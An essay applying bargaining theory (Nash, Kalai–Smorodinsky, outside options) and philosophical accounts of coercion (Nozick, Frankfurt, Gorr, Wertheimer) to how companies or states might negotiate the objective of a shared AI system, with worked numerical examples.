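# Coercive threats and legitimate walk-away options in bargaining over what AI should serve

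## How walk-away options shape a bargained AI objective

An artificial intelligence (AI) system works towards an objective that people give it, which may be one goal, several weighted goals, or a task with limits on how anyone may use the system. Often more than one party has a say in that objective. Two companies may pool their computing power to train one model. A government may want a developer to lift a use restriction, while the developer wants the government's contract. Two nations that could each build an AI alone may negotiate over a shared one because neither wants a race. The objective these parties agree on is the bargained objective.

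What a party gets from a bargain depends partly on its walk-away options, which are the things it could do without an agreement. A company that can train a good model by itself will hold out for better terms than one that cannot. Some walk-away options look like ordinary alternatives, such as building one's own system, buying from someone else or going without. Others look like threats, such as sabotaging a rival's data centre or punishing a firm until it gives in. Most people would let the ordinary alternatives influence the terms but would object to the sabotage. The exact difference is much harder to define, and philosophers, courts and bargaining theorists have developed several tests that sometimes give different answers.

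A proposal is a conditional statement of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The baseline is the situation with which we compare a proposal to see whether it makes its recipient worse off. A proposal is a threat if the proposer will leave the recipient worse off than the baseline if she refuses, and an offer if refusing leaves her no worse off. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a chip maker will supply a laboratory only in return for a say over the laboratory's model. This is a threat if the baseline is continued supply, but an offer if the baseline is no supply.

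### What the parties divide

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, put the matter in a form that bargaining theory can handle. Two or more principals, who may be individuals, companies or states, consider building or obtaining one agent to act for all of them, and they need to settle how much the agent will prioritise each principal's interests. The natural model is a weighted sum. If U_A and U_B are numerical measures of how well things go for A and for B, the agent maximises

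w_A U_A + w_B U_B

and the parties bargain over the weights w_A and w_B.

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi supports this model when the principals share the same beliefs about the world. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, and every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of this kind. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A larger w_A generally leads to a different Pareto-optimal policy that A likes more and B likes less, so A and B need some basis other than efficiency for choosing the weights.

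Critch and Russell's result concerns principals who disagree about the facts. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, but no agent that gives each person's utility a fixed weight could follow it. Critch and Russell prove that the weights of an optimal policy shift over time towards the principal whose predictions fit what the agent observes. Parties with different forecasts of how AI will develop might therefore bargain over a rule for changing the weights as well as over the initial weights.

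Companies and states seldom have explicit utility functions, and they are more likely to argue over text. One such text is a model's specification, in which the developer states whose instructions the model follows, what it refuses, and how it settles conflicts between the two. Another is a set of use restrictions, such as a sales contract clause that bars a customer from using the model for surveillance. A party gains when the wording moves towards what it wanted. Bargaining theory requires only that each party can rank the possible wordings and say how much it would risk to get a better one.

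For the arithmetic it is easier to think of something divisible. Suppose that A and B have joint use of an AI and divide its effort between their two goals, and that each party's payoff equals the percentage of effort it receives, so that the payoffs sum to 100. (Shares of effort and weights in a sum are different quantities. If each party's utility grew with the square root of the effort spent on its goal, a 65/35 division of effort would correspond to weights of about 0.58 and 0.42.)

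### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave a new treatment of two-person bargaining that economists still use as their standard model. It needs two inputs. One is the set of payoffs that the parties could reach together. The other is the disagreement point, written (d_A, d_B), which holds the payoffs that A and B receive if no agreement is reached. The solution is the feasible pair of payoffs (u_A, u_B) that maximises the product of the gains:

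(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

When the payoffs sum to 100, u_B equals 100 − u_A, and the product becomes (u_A − d_A)(100 − u_A − d_B). Its derivative with respect to u_A is zero where the two factors are equal, which is to say where A and B gain the same amount over their disagreement payoffs. Solving for A's share gives

u_A = (100 + d_A − d_B) / 2

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, described two ways to derive a solution that uses a product. The first starts from axioms, general properties that a solution ought to have, and shows that only one outcome in each case satisfies them all. The usual list has four axioms. No other feasible outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Changing the units or zero point used to measure one party's utility does not change which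 outcome is chosen. Removing an outcome that the parties would not have chosen from the feasible set does not change their choice either. The second derivation models the negotiation itself as a game in which each player looks after its own interest.

We return to A and B, now with three assumptions about what happens when talks fail. Negative numbers stand for harm on the same scale as effort, so −40 is a loss as bad for B as gaining 40 percentage points of effort would be good.

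| What happens if there is no deal | Disagreement point (A, B) | Total gain from a deal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things stay as they are | (20, 20) | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A builds its own AI | (40, 10) | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| A sabotages B at a cost to itself | (10, −40) | 130 | 75 | 25 |

If things would stay as they are without a deal, each party has 20 to fall back on, and they split the AI's effort evenly. If A would build its own AI, A has 40 without a deal and B has only 10, because it would face a competitor. A deal then adds 50 points, which they split equally, so the AI's effort goes 65/35 in A's favour. If A would resort to sabotage, it has only 10 without a deal, less than if it did nothing. But B has −40, so A's share under a deal rises to 75.

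Because the formula depends only on the difference d_A − d_B, A's share of the AI's effort rises by half a point for each point A would gain by walking away and for each point B would lose. When A would build its own AI, its share rises by 15 points over the even split. Ten of those points come from A's own better prospects (20 points, halved) and five from the damage to B (10 points, halved). When A would sabotage B, its share rises by 25 points, because the harm to B adds 30 and the cost to A subtracts 5. This increase is a pure case of threat advantage, the larger share that a party gains because it can hurt the others more than they can hurt it. The example also shows that an option can harm the other side and still be a fair alternative rather than a threat, since building a rival AI harms B too and that harm increases A's share.

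The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the best-known alternative to Nash's product, also rewards A for harming B. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. At (20, 20) each party could gain at most 60 points, and at (40, 10) at most 50, so A again gets 50 and 65. Sabotage gives A less than it does under Nash's product. No deal can give A more than 100, so from 10 it could gain at most 90, while B could gain 130 by going from −40 to 90. Equal fractions of those gains leave A with about 63, which is well above the even split of 50 but slightly below the 65 it would get by building its own AI.

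With more than two parties, the formula carries over (each gets its disagreement payoff plus an equal part of the total gain), but a party can now also leave with some of the others. Suppose that A, B and C would each have nothing without a deal, so they split the 100 units of effort equally, about 33 each. Suppose A and B can also build their own AI, worth 80 to the two of them. They could take 40 each and drop C, so the three-way split will not hold. If every pair had such an option, no division of 100 could satisfy all the pairs, since the shares would have to add up to at least 120. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise between agents who cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) shows that the Nash solution sometimes fails in this way and that in some settings no stable division exists. In his underlying cases, cooperation between two players harms a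 third, as cooperation between two AI developers might harm the rest of an industry.

### Choosing a threat before the talks

So far we have taken the disagreement point as given. But if A knows that the formula will settle the talks, it has good reason to choose its walk-away option for its effect on the outcome. Nash extended the theory to such cases in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), a journal article with the same title as the RAND paper.

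The 1953 game has two stages. Each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The parties then learn each other's threats and make their demands. If the demands are compatible, each party receives what it demanded; otherwise, both threats go into effect. The demand stage alone has many equilibria, meaning pairs of demands where neither party would gain by changing only its own. Any two demands that add up to 100 and give each party at least its disagreement payoff form an equilibrium. Nash needed a further argument to single out the pair that maximises the product. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) developed a suggestion about this that Nash had made but not pursued, which they think gives the solution a stronger justification.

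The demand stage gives A a share of (100 + d_A − d_B)/2, so in the threat stage A chooses the threat that makes d_A − d_B largest. The difference is 0 if A threatens to leave things as they are, 30 if it threatens to build its own AI, and 50 if it threatens sabotage, so A threatens sabotage. In equilibrium the parties agree, no sabotage occurs, and the AI spends 75% of its effort on A's goal.

Suppose B can threaten A in the same way, so that from a starting point of (20, 20) either party can give up 10 points to reduce the other's payoff by 60. If both threaten, the disagreement point is (−50, −50), and the split returns to 50/50 because the two payoffs are equal. If only one party drops its threat, its share falls from 50 to 25, so neither has an incentive to do so alone. Mutual threats therefore lead to the same division as no threats, but if talks break down, each party is left 70 points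 worse off than it would have been without them.

Threats can also leave the weaker party worse off than if nobody had bargained. Treutlein compared two possible disagreement points. One was the ordinary equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for itself, and the other was Nash's threat point, in which players choose their disagreement actions to improve their bargaining position. He found that bargaining from the threat point sometimes produces an outcome worse than the ordinary equilibrium. In the example, if A's sabotage would push B down to −60 instead of −40, A's share becomes (100 + 10 + 60)/2 = 85 and B's becomes 15, which is less than the 20 B had before bargaining. B still accepts because refusing would leave it with −60, and the deal counts as a gain for both players when measured against the threat point.

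This argument assumes that A's threat is binding. If the talks fail, A could build its own AI and have 40, or carry out the sabotage and have 10. Sabotage would no longer serve any purpose, so an A that is free to choose would not go through with it. If B foresees this, the threat has no effect. Nash's static model avoids this problem by assuming that the parties are committed to their threats. Abreu and Pearce apply the same reasoning to infinitely repeated two-player games with contracts, and they report that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. That makes sense, since a party has more reason to carry out a costly threat when its conduct today affects later rounds. AI developers and governments deal with each other repeatedly. They can also commit themselves in other ways, such as through a law that triggers a penalty automatically or a public promise that would be embarrassing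 to break. So it would be rash to dismiss costly threats as bluffs in every AI negotiation, though many may be.

### The outside option principle

A quite different account of how alternatives affect a bargain gives different numbers. It starts from a model of alternating offers that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which neither party has an outside alternative. A proposes a division, and B accepts or rejects it. If B rejects it, B makes a counter-proposal, and so on. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the deal by a factor δ slightly below 1.

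Let x be the share that A demands when A proposes, y the share that B leaves to A when B proposes, and δ the fraction of a share's value that remains after a one-round delay. Each proposer offers the other just enough to accept rather than wait a round, so y = δx when B proposes and 1 − x = δ(1 − y) when A proposes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The party that proposes first gets about 53% of the total with δ = 0.9 and just over 50% with δ = 0.99, so the parties split nearly evenly when delay reduces the value of a share only slightly.

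An outside option is a walk-away option that ends the talks for a fixed payoff. Suppose B offers A 50 points, and A could instead leave and build its own AI, worth 40. B knows that leaving would make A 10 points worse off than accepting, so A can't get more by threatening to leave, and the split stays at 50/50. If the option is worth 65, A would leave rather than take 50, so B has to offer 65. B doesn't have to offer more, because A has no better alternative. Under what economists call the outside option principle, an option matters only if it beats what its holder would get from the talks without it, and the holder then receives exactly the option's value.

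The Nash formula gives A more when the same options are placed in the disagreement point. If walking away leaves B with 10, an option worth 40 to A gives A 65, and an option worth 65 gives A (100 + 65 − 10)/2 = 77.5. Under the outside option principle, A gets 50 and 65 respectively. The option of sabotage also leaves A with 50 under this principle, because sabotage is worth only 10 to A, who would never choose it over 50, and the harm to B does not enter the calculation.

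The right model depends on when the parties receive their payoffs. The disagreement point is what the parties have while the talks continue without agreement, whereas an outside option is something a party gets only by ending the talks. Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Reference points in sequential bargaining* with a sum of 80. If each player has a disagreement payoff of 20, they effectively bargain over the remaining 40. If one player instead takes an outside option of 20, the other player gets nothing and the remaining 60 are lost. An AI developer's own model belongs in the disagreement point if it already runs and earns money during the negotiations, but it is an outside option if the developer would start building it only after walking out. Similarly, a cyberattack that continues until the victim signs shifts the disagreement point, but a single act of revenge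 after the talks collapse does not. In a mixed case, something beyond the parties' control, such as a deadline or a third party's product launch, may cut the talks short. What each party would have then influences the terms even if neither would ever choose to leave.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two accounts against each other. They complained that economists had often naively entered outside options into the Nash formula as disagreement payoffs. In their experiment, two subjects bargained over £7 by alternating offers, and the sum shrank by a tenth after each round without agreement. One of the two could leave for an outside option worth nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the treatment. The Nash formula with outside options as disagreement payoffs predicts that the holder of the £2 option gets the £2 plus half of the remaining £5, or £4.50,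 and that the holder of the £4 option gets £5.50. The outside option principle predicts about £3.50 for the £2 option, the same as for no option at all, and £4 for the £4 option. Agreements clustered near the even split in the treatments with nothing and with £2, and not far from £4 in the treatment with £4, which fits the outside option principle better than the conventional prediction.

Brekke and colleagues repeated the test with more extreme walk-away options. Some subjects earned their options in a contest that took real effort, while others got theirs by chance. Only options that were better than the bargaining outcome changed the division, whether or not subjects had earned them. In other sessions, each player contributed part of the sum being divided. These contributions had no value outside the deal, so under standard theory they should not have affected the division. But players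 who had earned a larger contribution than their partner's felt entitled to a larger share, and took one when they were the proposer.

The laboratory evidence is mixed. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the risk of a forced end to the talks and the order of moves. Their data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and many outcomes were inefficient. Players without an option demanded more than the theory allows, and players with an option seemed to expect this. Even so, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ more. From the three experiments I conclude only that options a party would actually use affect bargaining more than options it would not, not how much more. Players in all three also bargained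 over small, known sums, whereas the value of an untrained AI system is neither small nor known. A party that can make others overestimate its outside option may also gain from an option it does not have.

### Rawls against Braithwaite

Both models predict what self-interested parties would settle for, not whether the result is fair. The terms of a deal can reflect a standard of fairness that the parties accept, what each party could do without the deal, or both. A and B might split the AI's effort evenly because they regard each other as equals, or because neither has a better alternative. These two reasons give the same division at (20, 20), but different divisions once A's alternatives improve.

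In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the philosopher Braithwaite (1955) tried to derive a fair division from the parties' alternatives to agreement. In his example, two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter named Matthew and a classical pianist named Luke, disturb each other when they play. Braithwaite used game theory to divide the evenings between them, and his solution gave Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

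Rawls (1958) objected to Braithwaite's method in a footnote to *Justice as Fairness*, an early statement of his theory of justice. He argued that Matthew gets more evenings only because he prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. This gives Matthew a threat advantage, since the noise that follows a breakdown would hurt Luke more. If their tastes were reversed, Luke would have the advantage. He added that if Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke were a violinist who played sonatas, Braithwaite's method would make it fair for Matthew to drum whenever he liked. He concluded that division according to threat advantage is not a principle of fairness.

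In an AI case much like the drummer's, two developers bargain over safety restrictions on a shared system, and the alternative is an unrestrained race. If one developer minds the race much less because it is less worried about a disaster, it gets the larger say over the restrictions, by the same reasoning as in the trumpet and piano example.

Rawls argued that we cannot derive an analysis of fairness from the parties' preferences and relative positions if we take these as given, whatever they are. He accepted game theory as mathematics and as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave. In his own procedure, people first agree on principles for judging complaints and bind themselves to these principles for future cases whose details they cannot foresee. They will therefore be wary of a rule that favours whoever can do the most damage, because next time that may be somebody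 else.

*Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later passage in which Rawls restates the complaint more broadly, denying that threat advantage, political power, wealth or native endowments are a basis of political justice. On that view, A's ability to build its own AI is as suspect as its ability to sabotage B, because a head start in computing power is the sort of historical advantage Rawls wanted to exclude. But Rawls was writing about principles for the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. He was not claiming that a shopkeeper may never mention a better offer. A use restriction in one customer's contract seems closer to the shopkeeper's case, while an objective for a system on which a whole society depends seems closer to the basic structure. Many cases between the two are open to dispute.

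By contrast, a tradition of social contract theory that runs from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier sees morality as an arrangement from which everyone gains, which means it has to take account of what people would have without it. If A's own AI would be worth 60 to A, and an even split gives A only 50, A will leave. Treutlein makes a related point that putting several parties' utilities on a common scale and adding them up, a popular way to combine their goals, may leave some parties worse off than if they had never joined. A standard of fairness that ignores every alternative therefore risks producing an agreement that no party with a good alternative will sign.

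Hardly anyone wants to count every walk-away option, but if none count, the parties have no reason to stay in the bargain. Party A's share of what the AI does is 50, 65 or 75 percent, depending on which options may enter the disagreement point.

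## Comparing a proposal with what would otherwise have happened

If some walk-away options may shape a bargain and others may not, the parties need a way to sort them. One approach tries to do this with facts alone, by predicting what would have happened to the recipient without the proposal and asking whether refusing it would leave her worse off than that. The approach goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Coercion*, earlier writers had mostly associated coercion with force and violence, especially by the state. Nozick looked instead at how a conditional proposal changes somebody's reasons for acting, and he influenced nearly all later analytic philosophy on the subject.

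### Nozick's conditions

Nozick wanted to know what must be true for a person P to coerce another person Q into not doing some action A. In a robbery, P is the robber and A is keeping the wallet. He started from a definition by the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré and revised it case by case. A course handout on the essay, *Coercion* (2026), lists the conditions that result:

1. P threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A, and knows that he is threatening this.
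2. The threatened consequence makes A a substantially worse choice for Q than it was before.
3. Part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q. P need not want Q to give in. In the handout's example, a robber has bet that his victim will refuse to pay, but he still coerces her if she pays.
4. Q does not do A.
5. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely. If she complies only because she doesn't want to upset P, he has not coerced her.
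6. Q knows that P has threatened her. Suppose P says "One more step and you are dead", meaning that he will shoot. Q sees a loose rock overhead, takes his words for a warning and stops. She is being careful, and P has not coerced her.
7. Q would end up worse off if she did A and P carried out the threat. A man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you say another word gives you a reason to stop talking, but you lose nothing by going on.

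Under the fourth condition, if Q refuses, P has only attempted coercion. Kiener reports in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that most theorists agree with Nozick about this. The condition is not a problem here, because a bargained objective exists only once the parties have agreed to it.

The second condition doesn't specify how bad the consequence has to be. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) proposes that P coerces Q only if complying is sufficiently better for Q than refusing and suffering the consequence. "Your money or your life" meets any sensible threshold. Zimmerman is unsure whether a threat to throw ink on Q's $200 blazer unless Q pays $199 does.

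The Nash formula has no such threshold, so a threat too mild to coerce anyone still changes the terms. In a bargain over what an AI should do, whether a proposal is a threat therefore matters more than whether it meets all seven conditions, but the list uses the word "threat" without defining it.

### Threats, offers and the expected course of events

Conditional threats and ordinary offers share the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a robber could say "your money or your life", but so could a pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug. The wording is the same, so the difference between the robber's threat and the company's offer depends on the baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened.

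For Nozick, the baseline is the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this into a procedure that separates what P will do if Q complies from what he will do if she doesn't, then compares the outcome Q likes less with the baseline.

An armed robber tells a passer-by that he will harm her if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. She would rather lose her valuables than be harmed. Being harmed is worse than the baseline, because people who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the proposal is a threat. A salesman tells a customer that he will provide a holiday only if she pays. She would rather pay for the holiday than go without it, but going without it is no worse than the baseline, because people don't normally get free holidays, so the proposal is an offer.

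Some proposals, which philosophers call "throffers", combine a reward with a penalty, such as $10 for complying and death for refusing. They count as threats under this procedure because the less-liked outcome is worse than the baseline, however good the reward is. A government would therefore be making a threat if it offered an AI developer a contract for dropping a use restriction and said it would punish the developer for keeping it.

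### When the normal and the right come apart

The procedure works as long as everyone knows what is normal. In Nozick's best-known example, "normal" has two meanings. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day he tells the slave that he will not beat him tomorrow if, and only if, the slave now does A, a task that is unpleasant but less so than a beating.

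Suppose an owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. The slave likes the beating less than doing A, so we compare the beating with the baseline. If the baseline is what we would predict from the owner's past conduct, the slave can expect a beating anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the owner has made an offer. If the baseline is what morality requires, the slave would be neither beaten for no reason nor owned, so refusing leaves him far worse off and the owner has made a threat. Most people would say that a slave who does A to escape the beating acts under a threat, which counts against the predicted baseline.

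Nozick did not conclude that the moral baseline should always take priority, and another of his cases shows why. A drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but today he says the addict must beat somebody up to get it. We would predict that the addict could buy his dose as usual, so refusing leaves him worse off than predicted. If morality requires the supplier to supply no drugs, refusing leaves the addict no worse off than under the moral baseline. Nozick thought the supplier was making a threat, which is the answer the predicted baseline gives.

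When the expected and morally required courses of events differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course, in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the expected one, in which he pays $20, so both proposals are threats. In a variation on the drug case, the police have arrested the usual supplier, and a stranger who had nothing to do with the arrest proposes the same beating in return for drugs. The addict would now get no drugs on either baseline, so the stranger's proposal is an offer, though a nasty one.

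Zimmerman gives a reason for the rule, which might otherwise seem ad hoc. A robbery victim who hands over her money does what she most wants to do in the circumstances, but she doesn't want to face the choice at all. In his view, she is unfree because that wish is frustrated. If so, her preferences about the situation before the proposal are part of what makes coercion objectionable. Zimmerman still uses the expected course of events as his baseline and calls the slave owner's proposal a coercive offer.

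### Letting preference decide every case

Gorr (1986), in *Toward A Theory of Coercion*, objected that if the recipient's preference matters when the two baselines differ, it is hard to see why it should stop mattering when they are the same. Gorr's account makes that preference the controlling factor in all cases.

But people can prefer almost anything. A worker who shirks would prefer to keep her wages, and a customer who doesn't pay his bills would prefer to keep his electricity. Measured against these preferences, "work or I will fire you" and "pay or we will cut you off" are both threats. Gorr tried to limit which preferences count. They must concern something P does, not something he fails to do, so a shopkeeper who doesn't give his goods away is not threatening anyone. But dismissing a worker and disconnecting a customer are actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes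 to Coercion* gives both as examples that his limits probably fail to exclude. Gorr also openly accepted the odd result that if Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's watching television, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee, Smith is coercing Jones.

In a bargain over an AI's objective, Gorr's rule would count very few alternatives as fair. A party that builds its own AI creates a competitor that the other side would prefer not to face, so under this rule, saying "agree or I will build my own" is a threat, just as sabotage is. The rule therefore cannot explain why people object to sabotage but tolerate building a separate AI.

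### Taking the proposer's intervention away

In 1973, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a different objection to using the expected course of events as the baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected, so on Nozick's test he seems to be threatening them, though he has only made a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed asking how the recipient would have fared without the proposer's intervention. A companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls this the "subtraction baseline". Without the merchant's intervention, the customer keeps her money and has no goods. She is in the same position if she refuses the new price, so the merchant makes an offer. Without the robber's intervention, the passer-by keeps both her money and her life, so the robber makes a threat.

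The subtraction baseline also seems to handle the slave case without any premise about rights. The owner intervenes by beating the slave. Without the beating, the slave is unharmed, so the owner's proposal is a threat no matter how many mornings he has beaten the slave before.

But it is not always clear what to subtract. *Coercive Offers* (Stevens, 1988) shows that the test gives the wrong answer when someone proposes not to intervene. A magistrate tells an offender that he will not fine her if, and only if, she pleads guilty. The fine is the intervention, and without it she would pay nothing, so the test classes his proposal as a threat. Stevens regards it as an offer not to impose a penalty. The opposite error occurs when a parent tells a child who keeps misbehaving that he will get no pocket money if he continues. Giving the money is the intervention, and without it the child has none,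 so the test classes an obvious threat as an offer.

Frankfurt replied that withholding a benefit amounts to a threat if the recipient cannot get it elsewhere, needs it to avoid a serious loss of welfare, and must meet an unfair or improper demand to receive it. Stevens accepts the first condition and rejects the other two. Someone who owes you a million dollars and will repay it only if you do him a favour is threatening you, even if you don't need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler that she will lose her job unless she stops is also threatening her, even though his demand is fair.

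The extra conditions also change the verdict on the drug supplier. Stevens applies the basic test and classifies the proposal as an offer, since the addict would have no drugs without the supplier. The handout on Frankfurt applies all three conditions and classifies it as a threat, since the addict depends on the supplier, needs the drug, and would have to commit an assault to get it. Stevens thinks "offer" is the better answer, because the supplier has only raised his price. Whichever answer is right, a condition about unfair prices brings back the moral judgement that a factual baseline was supposed to avoid.

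### A developer that already copies

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained its AI assistant for years on articles that it copies from a group of publishers without their consent. It now offers to stop the unlicensed copying if the publishers accept its licence terms. The licence would also settle part of the assistant's objective, namely how far it answers readers' questions itself rather than sending readers to the publishers' pages.

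Suppose that a deal gives the two sides 100 points to divide. If there is no deal and the copying continues, the developer has 45 and the publishers 15. If there were no deal and no copying, the developer would have 20 and the publishers 40. Suppose also that the parties refuse to let threats shape their bargain: if the developer's proposal is a threat, they replace its walk-away option with the baseline. The Nash formula then gives these results:

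| Test | Baseline | Proposal | Developer's share | Publishers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected course of events | Copying continues | Offer | 65 | 35 |
| Nozick's preference rule, if the copying is wrong | No copying | Threat | 40 | 60 |
| Nozick's preference rule, if the copying is permissible | Copying continues | Offer | 65 | 35 |
| Gorr's rule | No copying | Threat | 40 | 60 |
| Frankfurt's subtraction | No copying | Threat | 40 | 60 |

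The deal gives the publishers 35 points. That is 20 more than they would have if the developer kept copying, which is the expected course of events, but 5 fewer than the 40 they would have if the developer had never copied anything. The choice of baseline therefore changes the measured effect of the deal by 25 points.

Nozick's rule can't be applied until someone decides whether the copying is wrong. The publishers' preference matters only if the expected course of events differs from the morally required one, and the developer and the publishers disagree about whether it does. Gorr's rule doesn't require settling that question, but the publishers would win under it even if their only complaint were about the assistant's prose style and the developer wanted a fee to change it.

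Frankfurt's test favours the publishers because the copying is something the developer does to them, as the fine is something the magistrate does to the offender. The result would reverse if the developer had already finished copying and now offered to delete the copies. The deletion would then be the intervention, and without it the copies would remain, so the developer would be making an offer.

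### What facts alone can settle

A purely factual baseline is attractive because the parties don't have to agree on rights first. The developer and the publishers may never agree on whether training on published work wrongs anyone, but they could use server logs to establish what the developer has been copying and since when. Zimmerman makes a similar point about the long dispute over whether capitalist wage bargains are coercive. Socialists and their opponents thought they were arguing about freedom. If coercion meant violating rights, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and after that nobody would care whether the wage bargain counts as coercive.

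A factual baseline also lets people describe justified pressure accurately. Kiener reports that defenders of non-moralized accounts want to say that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing the gunman, even though the officer is acting lawfully. Similarly, people could agree that a regulator has threatened an AI developer while disagreeing about whether the threat was justified.

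A predicted baseline, however, favours whoever has made harm routine. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* illustrates the objection with a sadist who claims his morbid fantasy as part of his normal baseline. Suppose a second developer has never copied the publishers' work but announces that it will start next month unless they accept the same licence. Refusing either developer leads to copying, and the harm to the publishers could be the same. Yet under this baseline the newcomer is making a threat and the established copier an offer, only because the established copier began earlier. A developer that expected to negotiate under this rule would have a reason to start copying as soon as it could, so that the copying would be part of the normal course of events when talks began.

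One repair is to fix the baseline at a date before the copying began. The baseline would still be a matter of fact, and copying after that date would no longer improve anyone's position. But the parties would have to agree on the date, and the developer would want a later one than the publishers would. An early enough date would also exclude changes that nobody complains about, such as readers the publishers gained through search engines. To justify excluding the copying but keeping those gains, the publishers would probably have to argue that the copying wronged them.

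## Comparing a proposal with what the other party is owed

If the publishers argue that the copying wronged them, they are comparing the licence with what the developer owes them, not with what would otherwise have happened. This makes their baseline moralized. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the best-known defence of such a baseline, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the starting point for later scholarship. Wertheimer developed his account from how American courts reason about contracts, criminal responsibility, plea bargains, blackmail, and consent to searches and medical procedures.

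### Wertheimer's two conditions

In Wertheimer's view, a proposal coerces someone only if it meets two conditions, which we can call the rights condition and the choice condition:

- **Rights condition:** if the recipient refuses, the proposer will make her worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating one of her rights. A proposal that meets this condition is a threat.
- **Choice condition:** the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

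A man who says he will step on your foot unless you sell him your house is threatening to wrong you, but you can reasonably refuse, so he doesn't coerce you. A patient who will die without an operation has no reasonable choice but to pay the surgeon's usual fee, yet the surgeon doesn't coerce the patient either if she has no duty to operate for free. Nozick took a similar view of wages in a passage Zimmerman quotes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that a worker who must take a bad job or starve still takes it voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

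Wertheimer thought that the choice condition requires a moral judgement as well as a factual one. We might say that the threat of a beating left someone no choice but to sign a contract, but not that it left her no choice but to commit murder. The pressure is the same in both cases, but what she may reasonably do to escape it is different. *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness* defends a similar test, also based on contract law, in which the amount of pressure is a factual question and only the wrongness of applying it is a moral one. The argument for including the moral question is that facts about a person's state of mind, or how bad her alternatives are, can't explain why we regard some hard choices as voluntary and others as involuntary.

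### Choosing a baseline to suit the purpose

Wertheimer did not think one baseline suits every case. A teaching handout, *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), lists his three tests for setting the baseline. The statistical and moral tests correspond roughly to Nozick's expected and morally required courses of events. The phenomenological test depends on how the recipient sees or feels the proposal.

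Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning swimmer only for $10,000. Under the statistical test this is an offer, because the swimmer would otherwise drown. Under the moral test it is a threat if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him, because a swimmer who refuses to pay loses a rescue he should get for free. The swimmer will probably experience it as an offer, because he sees himself as about to drown. Wertheimer calls such a proposal an exploitative offer, meaning one that leaves the recipient better off than he is but worse off than he should be.

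Which test to use depends on why we are asking. Wertheimer rejected what he called the equivalence thesis, the idea that all claims of coercion are true under the same conditions. For example, pressure that is enough to invalidate a confession may not be enough to excuse a crime.

In a bargain over an AI's objective, what a party has to show to claim coercion depends on what it wants the claim to achieve. A developer that wants a court to cancel the agreement has to show that it could not reasonably have refused. A developer that released a dangerous model under pressure and now wants to escape blame would probably have to show more. But if the parties only want to decide which walk-away options may enter the disagreement point, the rights condition may be enough. Since even a mild threat changes the terms, the threatened party could fairly ask to exclude the other side's wrongful options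 even if it could have withstood them.

### Three proposals from an AI negotiation

Suppose A and B are negotiating over a shared AI, with the payoffs used earlier, and A says "we will train our own model". Doing so would leave B with 10 points instead of the 20 it has now. But B has no general right to be free of competitors, so A isn't making a threat. A's option stays in the disagreement point, and the AI's effort is split 65/35 in A's favour. This holds even if B depends on A so heavily that it has no reasonable choice but to agree. The answer would change if A had promised to work only with B, or planned to start from a model stolen from B.

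Now suppose A says "we will corrupt your training run". A training run is the long computation that fits a model to data, and A could ruin it by slipping in bad data or tampering with the machines. B has a right to its own computers and data on almost any view, so A is making a threat. If the parties replace that threat with the situation in which A leaves B alone, the split is 50/50 instead of 75/25.

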